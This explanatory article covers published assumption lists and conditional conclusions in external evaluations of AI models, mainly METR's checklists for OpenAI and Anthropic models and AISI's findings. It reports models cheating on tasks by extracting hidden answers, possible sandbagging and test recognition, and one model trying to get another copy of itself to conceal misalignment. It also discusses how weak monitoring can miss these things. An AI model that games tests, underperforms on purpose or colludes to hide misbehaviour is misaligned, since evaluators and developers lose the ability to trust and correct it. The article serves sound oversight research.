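# Assumption lists and conditional conclusions in external evaluations of AI models

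## What is an assumption list, and why do evaluators publish one?

An assumption list is a published list of the premises on which an evaluator's judgment about the risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) model depends. One premise might be that the developer did not train the model to hide its abilities. The evaluator then draws a conclusion assuming that everything on the list is true, which is called a conditional conclusion.

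METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, took up the practice in 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answered an "assurance checklist" when METR evaluated its model GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes this checklist as new. METR has since put similar questions to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and to OpenAI again.

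### External evaluators and what they can see

An external evaluator is a private or governmental organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. METR and Apollo Research are private, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. Evaluators can do some of this work without anyone's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with developers, and the other three tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens (the units used to measure model usage). Since October 2025, METR has also published reviews of risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own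 models. In a review, the developer supplies the argument and most of the evidence, and the evaluator looks for weaknesses.

A partnership with a developer can give evaluators access to a model before release, on the developer's terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator receives into access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access lets the evaluator query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning traces (also called its chain of thought), the text it produces while working towards an answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the system, including the option of training the model further. Charnock and colleagues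 found that evaluators often get only black-box access, limited and often unverifiable information, and days rather than weeks to work. For example, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR (2026) had fairly generous access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI let it use the final checkpoint (a saved version of a model at one point in its training) and a variant that OpenAI called "railfree" through a programming interface. OpenAI also provided the raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up its own coding tool, and updated written answers to a questionnaire. The participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further by giving METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

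Evaluators usually still cannot see the training data, the reward signals (the scores by which training strengthens some outputs and weakens others), or the daily use of the model by the developer's own staff. They learn about these mostly by asking the developer, and they often cannot check a written answer about training against the training records. For example, METR noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computation from one model to its successor.

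More access would reduce this dependence but not end it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what an evaluator needs for good work, starting with technical means: a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch off safeguards, and access for further training. The list also includes regular discussions with the developer's staff about the model's capabilities, the techniques that bring them out, and the results of internal tests, so an evaluator with everything on it would still take some premises from the developer.

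### Why a test score is not yet a risk judgment

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator one week with a new model, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model could break into a defended company network without human help. The evaluator can't attack a real company, so it builds 100 practice tasks. It decides beforehand that a model that solves fewer than 30 poses no serious threat of this kind, and the model then solves 12.

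A model could score 12 even if it can solve more of the 100 tasks. The developer may have trained it to fail hacking tasks as a safeguard, in which case someone who stole the model could train the safeguard away and use any skill that remained. The model may have recognised the tasks as a test and failed them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Or the developer's engineers may have a tool that lets the model keep notes and retry failed steps, and with it the model solves 45 tasks, but nobody told the evaluator about the tool. Running the tasks again would not distinguish any of these cases from a model that can solve only 12. The developer can check its own records to settle the questions about its safeguard and its tool, but the evaluator has to ask the developer or make an assumption.

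*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the general form of the inference. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, try to get the model to do them, and restrict the model if it succeeds. If it fails, they infer that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release. This inference holds only if evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm. Success at the proxy task must also be necessary for success at the real one, since a model that can reach the harmful result by another path may fail every proxy and still be dangerous. Finally, evaluators must have drawn out what the model can do, a process called elicitation.

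Barnett and Thiergart think the premise about elicitation may be defensible when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can receive better tools than the public will have. But if the danger is a model acting on its own, the evaluator has to come close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to justify claiming this. AISI also thought its own methods had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much from a model as a well-motivated actor could.

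Sometimes the score itself is in doubt. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It did not regard any figure from this exercise as robust. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It also judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That judgment may have been reasonable, but it relied largely on evidence from outside METR's own test, namely other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

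METR treats this mixture as normal. METR (2025) planned to base its regular risk assessments initially on the real-world impacts of AI, capability tests, extrapolation, and information it requests from companies.

### Three kinds of premise

A premise is anything a conclusion depends on, whatever its source. Evaluators often list premises of quite different kinds under a single heading such as "key assumptions", sometimes in one table.

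A developer assertion is a premise that the evaluator took from the developer and did not establish itself. In the invented case, "We did not train the model to fail at hacking tasks" would be a developer assertion. The evaluator may look for evidence to support it. The premise is verified if the evaluator sees direct evidence that it is true, such as the complete training records. It is corroborated if the evaluator sees only indirect evidence that fits the premise without establishing it. During its 2025 review, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers. By the time of publication, it had spoken to one and noticed no substantial inconsistency, which is weak corroboration.

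An evaluator makes its own modelling assumptions to connect what it measured to what it wants to know. The most common is that a trend will continue. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025, METR asked how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. It estimated from past models how fast time horizons had been growing, projected that growth forward, and took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting range as its worst case. This was a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, below the level METR thought necessary for catastrophe by the routes it was considering. The projection assumes that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power breaks the trend. An outsider with METR's data could rerun the projection and dispute it, but could not test a statement about OpenAI's training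 methods in the same way.

Limits of scope concern what the evaluator did not examine. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers two routes to disaster: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that acquires resources and evades shutdown on its own. METR did not assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims match those of its makers), its use by criminals, its knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or its powers of persuasion. These omissions do not weaken the conclusion that risk from the two routes is low, but a reader who concludes that overall risk is low must also assume that the untested areas are harmless.

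A single assumption can also be of more than one kind. One row of METR's table of assumptions for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max concerns METR's own extrapolation and relies on confidential information from OpenAI for support. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because each has a different remedy: access to records or staff for a doubtful developer assertion, better data or argument for a doubtful modelling assumption, and another test for a limit of scope.

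A premise is critical if the conclusion would change if it were false. In the invented case, the tool the evaluator didn't know about raised the score from 12 to 45, which reverses the conclusion. If it had raised the score only to 15, the evaluator's ignorance of it would have been a minor flaw. METR similarly recommended in 2025 that Anthropic state which pieces of evidence in its risk report would change the conclusion if they proved incorrect.

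### Conditions, hedges and disclaimers

Evaluators can be careful by stating a conditional conclusion. The evaluator in the invented case might write: "If the developer did not train the model to fail at these tasks, and gave us its best tools, the model cannot break into a defended network unaided." If both conditions hold and the model breaks in unaided anyway, the evaluator was wrong. If the developer kept back a tool, the evaluator has made no error, but readers can no longer conclude that the model is unable to break in, nor can they infer that it is dangerous.

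"The model probably cannot break into a defended network" is a hedge. The word "probably" combines every source of doubt, including the small number of tasks, the unknown tools, and the chance that the developer lied. A reader cannot see which doubt matters most or what evidence would remove it. But an evaluator who hedges commits to an overall judgment, including a view on how likely the premises are to be true, which the conditional conclusion leaves out.

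A disclaimer limits how readers may use an evaluation, and it need not be about the model. AISI wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. METR said that readers should not treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because the report was subject to publication review. Publication review gives the developer the right to read, and sometimes to approve, an evaluator's report before it is published. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR said that it had changed no conclusion as a result of the review.

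One document can contain a condition, a limit of scope and a hedge. METR wrote of OpenAI's models after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that "if trends hold, further development would pose low risk for these threat models". "If trends hold" is a condition, and "for these threat models" limits the scope. Later in the document, METR hedged with unusual frankness, saying that the model was unlikely to be able to mislead METR significantly about its capabilities without leaving evidence, but that METR's own evidence for this was weak.

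### Why publish the list

Before METR introduced its checklist, Barnett and Thiergart made the case against evaluators questioning developers in private and publishing only the verdict. They wanted regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate. METR's practice borrows only part of this proposal. No regulator requires it, the evaluator writes the questions, and the developer may reply with an assurance and no supporting evidence.

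METR gave Anthropic a checklist to confirm assumptions that METR expected to be "load-bearing" for its assessment. It also said that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Because of confidentiality, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers in 2025, so it published only the questions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published summaries of OpenAI's assertions and noted that it had not independently verified them. When the evidence has to stay secret, a list of what the conclusion depends on may be the most that an evaluator can show.

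People can reasonably disagree about what publishing an assumption list achieves. It may inform readers, who learn what a conclusion depends on and can weigh it accordingly. It may shift responsibility to the developer, because a statement in the developer's name can later prove false. Or a tidy list may hide how little anyone outside the company checked. This last concern rests on a principle in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), that people should rely on a claim only as far as its evidence warrants and that a completed checklist is no substitute for the evidence.

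## What do METR's published lists say, and what rests on them?

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes four evaluations from August 2025 or later: OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). OpenAI answered METR's questions about each of its three models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR summarised the answers in a table, so readers can trace what each answer supports.

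### The GPT-5 checklist

METR tested GPT-5's abilities and had an AI system review the model's reasoning traces. METR reported that this review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

The way OpenAI trained the model could have made both kinds of evidence misleading. For example, if a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to produce traces that look innocent whatever it is doing. METR could not have ruled this out by reading more traces, because the training would have changed those too. It needed information from OpenAI, so it sent the checklist.

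METR concluded that further "incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a risk through automated AI research or through rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires resources and evades shutdown. METR counted an improvement as incremental if it was no larger than the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5, and involved no important change in the model's design or in what it could access. In November, METR acknowledged that this definition describes future risk in terms of future capability, which makes the conclusion partly circular. In its next report, METR instead asked what OpenAI might build within six months.

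METR wrote later in 2025 that the GPT-5 evaluation had inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry.

### Two weeks in November 2025

METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and sent OpenAI a "Developer Assurances" checklist the next day. OpenAI answered what METR called the most critical portions on 10 November. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was testing, and collected its main results after that. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on 14 November and published on 19 November.

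METR therefore had four days between receiving the answers and sharing its draft, and it also had to repeat much of its testing in that time. This left little time to follow up on unclear answers. METR's timetable gives no date for answers to the less critical parts of the checklist.

The published table lists five key assumptions alongside nine assertions from OpenAI. METR summarized the assertions in its own words and left out some of the detail that OpenAI had supplied. It thought the summaries were accurate and, for the assessment, assumed that the unverified statements were true.

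### From a test score to a conclusion about risk

METR's argument that OpenAI's models would pose low risk over the following six months began with 170 tasks. METR had estimates of how long each task would take a skilled human, mostly from contractors who had done them. It fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and the curve reached 50% at 2 hours and 42 minutes. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes.

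GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between two trends METR had found in earlier models, a doubling every seven months and a more recent doubling every four. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an ordinary improvement and that it could use past growth to project what might come next.

For the projection, METR assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model internally 60 days before the release. Moving the starting point back by 60 days raises every later value by about 20% if time horizons double every seven months, and by about 40% if they double every four. METR then resampled its data many times, varying both the starting value and the growth rate, and got a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes for April 2026. It believed most other ways of extrapolating from the same trend would give a worst case below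 20 hours, so it adopted 20 hours as a conservative ceiling.

METR judged that a model at this ceiling would still be too weak for either of the two routes to disaster. It would fail about half its attempts at projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Its time horizon at an 80% success rate would probably be about a quarter of its horizon at 50%. METR also reasoned that AI could not speed up AI research tenfold while people still had to review its code in detail, because reviewing and correcting the code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas.

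Experience outside the tests supported this judgment. Earlier agents had done worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. In a METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, though they thought the tools were making them faster.

OpenAI's assertions matter most at the beginning of METR's argument, where the figure of 2 hours and 42 minutes has to be roughly right. The later steps depend little on OpenAI, apart from the allowance of 60 days, but an error in the starting figure carries through the whole projection. If the true time horizon was one and a half times as long and growth stayed the same, the worst case for April would rise from 13 hours and 25 minutes to just over 20 hours. METR thought 20 hours was still below the dangerous level, so this would not prove the model's successors dangerous, but METR's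 published argument does not cover models above the ceiling.

METR's own checks show how easily the starting figure can move. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours and 28 minutes, which would put the April projection at about 17 hours by the same simple scaling. When METR also counted the model's cheating as success, the estimate rose to 5 hours and 15 minutes. METR described this as still far from concerning, which is reasonable for the model it had tested, but the same scaling gives about 26 hours for April. METR had good grounds for counting cheating as failure, because it had reviewed the runs by hand and found 14 unambiguous cases. Even so, the margin below the ceiling was too small to cover every plausible error.

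### What METR had besides OpenAI's word

Judging by the evidence in its report, METR verified none of OpenAI's nine assertions, corroborated four, and had only OpenAI's word for the other five. METR did not grade the assertions itself.

| OpenAI's assertion, as METR summarised it | Possible error if it is false | Conclusion that needs it | Other evidence in METR's report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
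| Training: OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities | The model can do more than it showed | The time horizon is about 2h42m | Scores close to the trend; results like GPT-5's on two long projects | Corroborated, weakly |
| Training: there was no direct pressure to hide misaligned reasoning in the traces | Traces look innocent because of training | The model did not sandbag | None that is independent of the traces | Only asserted |
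| Deceptive ability: the measured capabilities fit the growth in training compute | The model is a large leap and has concealed it | Experience with earlier models still applies | METR's own score was on trend | Corroborated |
| Deceptive ability: there is no particular reason to think the traces harder to monitor than METR would assume | Monitoring misses sandbagging | The model did not sandbag | Tests of the monitor; research on other models | Corroborated |
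| OpenAI's evidence: nothing known directly contradicts METR's core results | OpenAI has seen abilities that METR missed | The model is an ordinary improvement | Benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI | Only asserted |
| OpenAI's evidence: METR received any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Better tools would raise the score | The time horizon is about 2h42m | Tests of two other scaffolds | Corroborated, weakly |
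| Sabotage: OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | The model could corrupt evidence about itself | Significant tampering is unlikely | None about OpenAI's internal use | Only asserted |
| Sabotage: the model has no security-critical access or role without some human oversight | The model could weaken OpenAI's security unnoticed | Significant tampering is unlikely | None about OpenAI's internal use | Only asserted |
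| Projection: OpenAI shared confidential information about METR's assumptions | OpenAI is further ahead than METR allowed for | The worst case stays below 20 hours | METR says the information supports its ceiling | Only asserted |

METR's most direct evidence about sandbagging came from 81 transcripts in which it could see the model's reasoning. Thirty came from scenarios that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, leaking information or letting someone die, and the model did none of these. Another 20 came from the Subversion Strategy Evals, and 31 came from RE-Bench, METR's suite of AI research tasks, including 11 from an early checkpoint. METR read the first 30 by hand and ran a monitor based on GPT-5 over the other 51. The monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, and METR's reviewers judged all seven to be false positives.

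This is useful evidence against constant sandbagging, but weaker evidence against occasional sandbagging. Only the 31 RE-Bench transcripts came from tests of ability, where deliberate failure would lower a score. If the model had sandbagged in 9% of such runs, METR would have had about a 5% chance of seeing no case among 31, even with a perfect monitor. The actual monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. METR called its sample very limited and hoped to examine reasoning traces across all its main runs in future.

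METR also needed to know that the traces reflected the model's actual reasoning. It cited OpenAI's statement that it had not directly trained on the traces in a way that would discourage the model from discussing sandbagging. The transcripts can't confirm this statement, because METR relies on it to interpret them. They do contain some reasoning about cheating, which is weak evidence that OpenAI had not trained the model to leave such reasoning out. METR also found limited evidence that non-standard language was less common in these traces than in GPT-5's. Many changes in training could explain that, including pressure on the traces.

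The evidence is better on whether a monitor can understand such traces. In earlier research, METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. This supports OpenAI's assertion indirectly, since METR studied other models. The assertion is about GPT-5's reasoning traces rather than those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR did not explain why.

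METR put more weight on the new model's resemblance to earlier models. Those models were unreliable at long tasks, and published research suggested they were bad at hiding complicated reasoning from monitors, so a similar model would struggle to mislead METR without leaving signs. METR pointed out that this evidence came mostly from earlier models, so the new model could not have corrupted it by sandbagging.

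But this argument requires the new model to be similar to the old ones, and METR inferred the similarity partly from test scores, which sandbagging would lower. If those scores are in doubt, the remaining evidence is METR's impression of the model, OpenAI's benchmark scores, and OpenAI's assertion that the measured capabilities fit the growth in effective training compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). The assertion about compute is therefore close to a critical premise for the conclusion on sandbagging. METR could check that its own score fitted the historical trend, but its report contains no figures for the compute.

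METR tested some tools itself. It tried two alternatives to its usual scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in steps. One was OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and the other was a simple scaffold that condenses the model's earlier work when it becomes too long. Both seemed to do worse than the usual scaffold, and the estimated time horizon with Codex was below an hour, though METR did not use exactly the same tasks for the comparison. METR also allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. These results suggest that METR was not missing an easy improvement, but they provide little evidence about an internal tool that OpenAI had not shared.

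OpenAI also gave METR benchmark scores, which showed a mild improvement over GPT-5. These scores cannot independently support OpenAI's assertion that it knew of nothing contradicting METR's results, because a company that withheld a contrary finding could also withhold scores. METR's own tests on two large software projects are better evidence. Each project would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model and its early checkpoint made five attempts in total at each project and failed them all, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt got noticeably further than GPT-5 did.

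METR had no comparable evidence about the model's work inside OpenAI. Its report on GPT-5 had assessed whether a model could sabotage its developer, but METR dropped most of this question for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, saying that a convincing answer might require much deeper engagement with the developer. It kept the part about tampering with evidence, and OpenAI's two assertions about internal use bear on that part.

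The entry about the projection is the hardest to assess. In it, METR states that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions, but not what the information was or whether it supported them. METR explained in a footnote that it had chosen the 60 days before OpenAI told it anything, and that the information later made it more confident in the 20-hour ceiling. OpenAI therefore did not influence the original choice, which counts in METR's favour. The choice matters a good deal because, if time horizons double every four months, a real internal lead of about 130 days would be enough to raise the worst case to 20 hours. OpenAI knew how far ahead its internal models were, and METR may have learned it too, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of information they cannot see.

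### The qualifying words

METR summarised several of OpenAI's assertions in carefully limited terms. Because these are summaries, readers can't tell whether each limit came from OpenAI or METR. Either way, the limits affect how much each assertion rules out.

OpenAI said that there was no "direct" training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. This excludes a penalty on the reasoning traces themselves, but not indirect pressure. For example, a developer might penalise only final answers that reveal bad intentions, and the model might then learn to leave such intentions out of its reasoning as well. METR's assumption in the same row is broader than OpenAI's assertion, because it excludes any training that would encourage the model to hide relevant information or otherwise make the evaluation misleading.

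The word "known" limits two of OpenAI's assertions to what it had already discovered. A company can hardly promise more, since it cannot disclose a technique that nobody has found. But the word also makes the assertions depend on how hard OpenAI looked and whom it asked. An engineer might know of a helpful tool that the person completing the checklist did not. OpenAI also said only that no known evidence would "directly" contradict METR's "core" results, which could be true even if it had evidence that made those results less likely.

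The word "drastically" matters most for the numbers. OpenAI said it had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically. Many people would not call a 50% increase in the time horizon drastic, yet that would be enough to push METR's projection above its ceiling. Several smaller improvements could together have the same effect without any one of them being covered by OpenAI's statement. METR could have avoided the problem by asking about any improvement above a stated size.

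OpenAI's assertion about relying on the model for "critical" safety or evaluation functions leaves the company to decide which functions are critical. OpenAI might not count writing routine code for a safety test as critical, even though an error in that code could change the result. METR's corresponding assumption was that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities for sabotage, but routine work could provide one.

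"Some human oversight" could mean that an engineer approves every command before the model runs it, or that someone looks through a sample of logs at the end of the week. The first is much more likely to stop a harmful action. The assertion also covers only security-critical functions, so OpenAI could give the model other work with no oversight.

METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR task as a test. But none of OpenAI's nine assertions in the table addresses the important possibility that training had made the model better at recognising tests or more likely to behave differently in them. METR discussed this risk elsewhere in its report and said it had no great way to rule it out.

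### GPT-5.6 Sol and the answers METR did not list

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it "updated answers to key claims" from the questionnaire for METR's Frontier Risk Report (dated 19 May in METR's *Featured Research*). METR listed neither the claims nor the answers in its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers cannot tell from the post alone what OpenAI had updated or which answers METR's conclusion depended on.

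OpenAI's information mattered more this time because METR had no robust measurement of its own. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, but even that had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

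METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend for its conclusion about automated AI research. On the same basis, it believed the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

This argument is weaker than the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR first measured the model, found that it fitted the trend, and then used the trend to look ahead. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had no reliable measurement to compare with the trend. Past progress can make an ordinary improvement more likely than a leap, but it can't rule out a leap by a particular model. METR relied largely on OpenAI's scores for evidence of where this model stood. The conclusion may well have been correct, and METR was open about the failure of its own test. A list of OpenAI's answers would still have helped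 readers see how much of the remaining case came from the company.

METR's discussion of alignment contains further premises, which readers have to pick out of the text. METR had observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents. METR found this partly reassuring because, if OpenAI could notice and report this fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power.

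The inference depends on how OpenAI trained and monitored the model. METR credited the company with not training against the reasoning traces, extensively monitoring its internal use of the model, and sharing information about incidents. METR knew from its own dealings with OpenAI that the company had shared such information, but could not know whether it had shared everything important. METR offered no independent evidence in the post for the other two practices. It also described incidents that weaken the inference, including the model's attempts to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

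METR wrote that ordinary testing before release could not show whether future models were becoming better behaved or just better at evading OpenAI's monitors, because that required deep access to internal systems. It later obtained some of that access. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment. In October 2026 they reported a number of new vulnerabilities. Such testing provides direct evidence of how well the monitoring works, which questionnaire answers cannot provide.

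### Claude Opus 5.5

In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) set out to determine whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while Anthropic was developing the model. METR called the evaluation preliminary. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final version.

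METR had API access to the model for 10 business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in AI research and development, and another tested conceptual reasoning. Such tests provide evidence about what Anthropic could do with the finished model. An evaluator needs information from inside the company to determine how much AI helped build the model, because two equally capable models may have needed very different amounts of human work.

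METR said it was not trying to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in the company's policies, and that it was not assessing whether Opus 5.5 had particular alignment properties.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and safety, says that internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds, in support, that external testing produced consistent findings. METR had not set out to confirm Anthropic's determination, though a reader could take this passage to mean that an evaluator had done so. Consistent findings from outside tests corroborate a claim of this kind, but they do not verify what was happening inside the company.

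METR also had much greater access to Anthropic for a separate investigation, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation took 11 weeks. METR found that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. These findings address the question about the company's own progress far more directly than five tasks could, but they do not simply contradict Anthropic's statement in September, because the interval extends on both sides of a doubling and AI caused only part of the increase.

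The additional access also allowed METR to comment on Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR included the table because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main findings, on the grounds that publishing this evidence could help other developers progress faster. Unlike the earlier table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which listed the statements METR had accepted without checking, this one covers evidence that METR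 had seen but could not always show readers. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different view.

The need for inside information will probably grow as tests become less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Their evidence came from models already available to the public.

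## Do government institutes and other evaluators do the same?

AISI publishes findings about particular models on its blog, sometimes jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The qualifications in AISI's one-line summaries of these posts are about the tests. In September 2026 it reported that, "in simulations", OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that the real target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. It measured growth in cyber abilities on what it called "our narrow cyber suite". Its November 2025 alignment tests included "a pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI and CAISI called their joint work on the Chinese model Kimi K3 a "Preliminary Assessment".

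These are mostly limits of scope, and none of the summaries includes a statement that AISI took from a developer. The full reports may still contain such statements, because a one-line summary has no room for a list of premises. METR similarly gives its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report one line in its list of updates, which doesn't mention the private answers that METR discusses at length in the review. AISI's summaries show which caveats it puts first, but not how it treats developers' statements in the full reports.

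Some of AISI's findings depend on few assertions from the developer. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. If OpenAI had suppressed some of the model's abilities, the model would be stronger than AISI thought, but it would still have completed the attack. Cheating is a more serious threat to this kind of finding, and an evaluator can look for it in the transcripts without the developer's help. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

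A finding of weakness depends on more assumptions. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. As in the invented case of the 100 practice tasks, suppressed abilities or missing tools could explain the gap. AISI can reduce one source of underestimation on its own, by raising the usual limits on how much computing power an agent may use. It found that doing so changes the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. But extra computing power might not reveal an ability that a developer had deliberately suppressed.

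A test's limits can also hide reliance on a developer's assertion. AISI could describe what it saw in the snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 while relying little on Anthropic. But readers who apply those results to the released model must also assume that Anthropic made no important changes in between, which Anthropic is in a position to know.

### When the developer writes the argument

AISI has also worked on safety cases, in which developers would set out their own premises. In August 2024 it described a safety case as an organised argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting, whether during training or in use. It planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. In November 2024 it published a template for the part of a safety case that would show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

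Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One of these is that the training processes Anthropic used are somewhat unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Anthropic also names four limitations, including the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

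When METR reviews such a report, it starts from the developer's list of premises instead of writing its own. The developer knows its models better and may think of premises that an outsider would miss, but it may also leave out an inconvenient one. Anthropic had named several "load-bearing" claims that determined whether its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 would also apply to later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) recommended adding the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that might give it greater opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. METR thought the case against sabotage inside other AI companies would be substantially weaker without this premise.

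METR rated 15 of Anthropic's claims in that review on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly ("adequacy of information"), whether its reasoning supported the claim ("analytical rigor"), and whether METR believed the claim on all the evidence it had ("agreement"). METR also graded its objections by their effect on the report's key conclusion. A "critical" issue would have made METR significantly disagree with that conclusion, while a "significant" one created meaningful uncertainty without changing it. METR found no critical issues.

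This grading shows how far each doubt affects the conclusion, which METR's table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not. But none of the three ratings indicates whether METR verified a claim. Anthropic could get a good rating for information by explaining its evidence clearly, even if METR could not check it. For example, METR gave full marks to Anthropic's claim that its standard training practices were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. The non-public evidence that METR lists for the review consists of documents and answers from Anthropic, and does not include training records.

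### Private answers in the March 2026 review

METR received a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public version. It also received a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where this material influenced its views. When an answer removed an objection entirely, METR sometimes kept the objection in its text under the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence".

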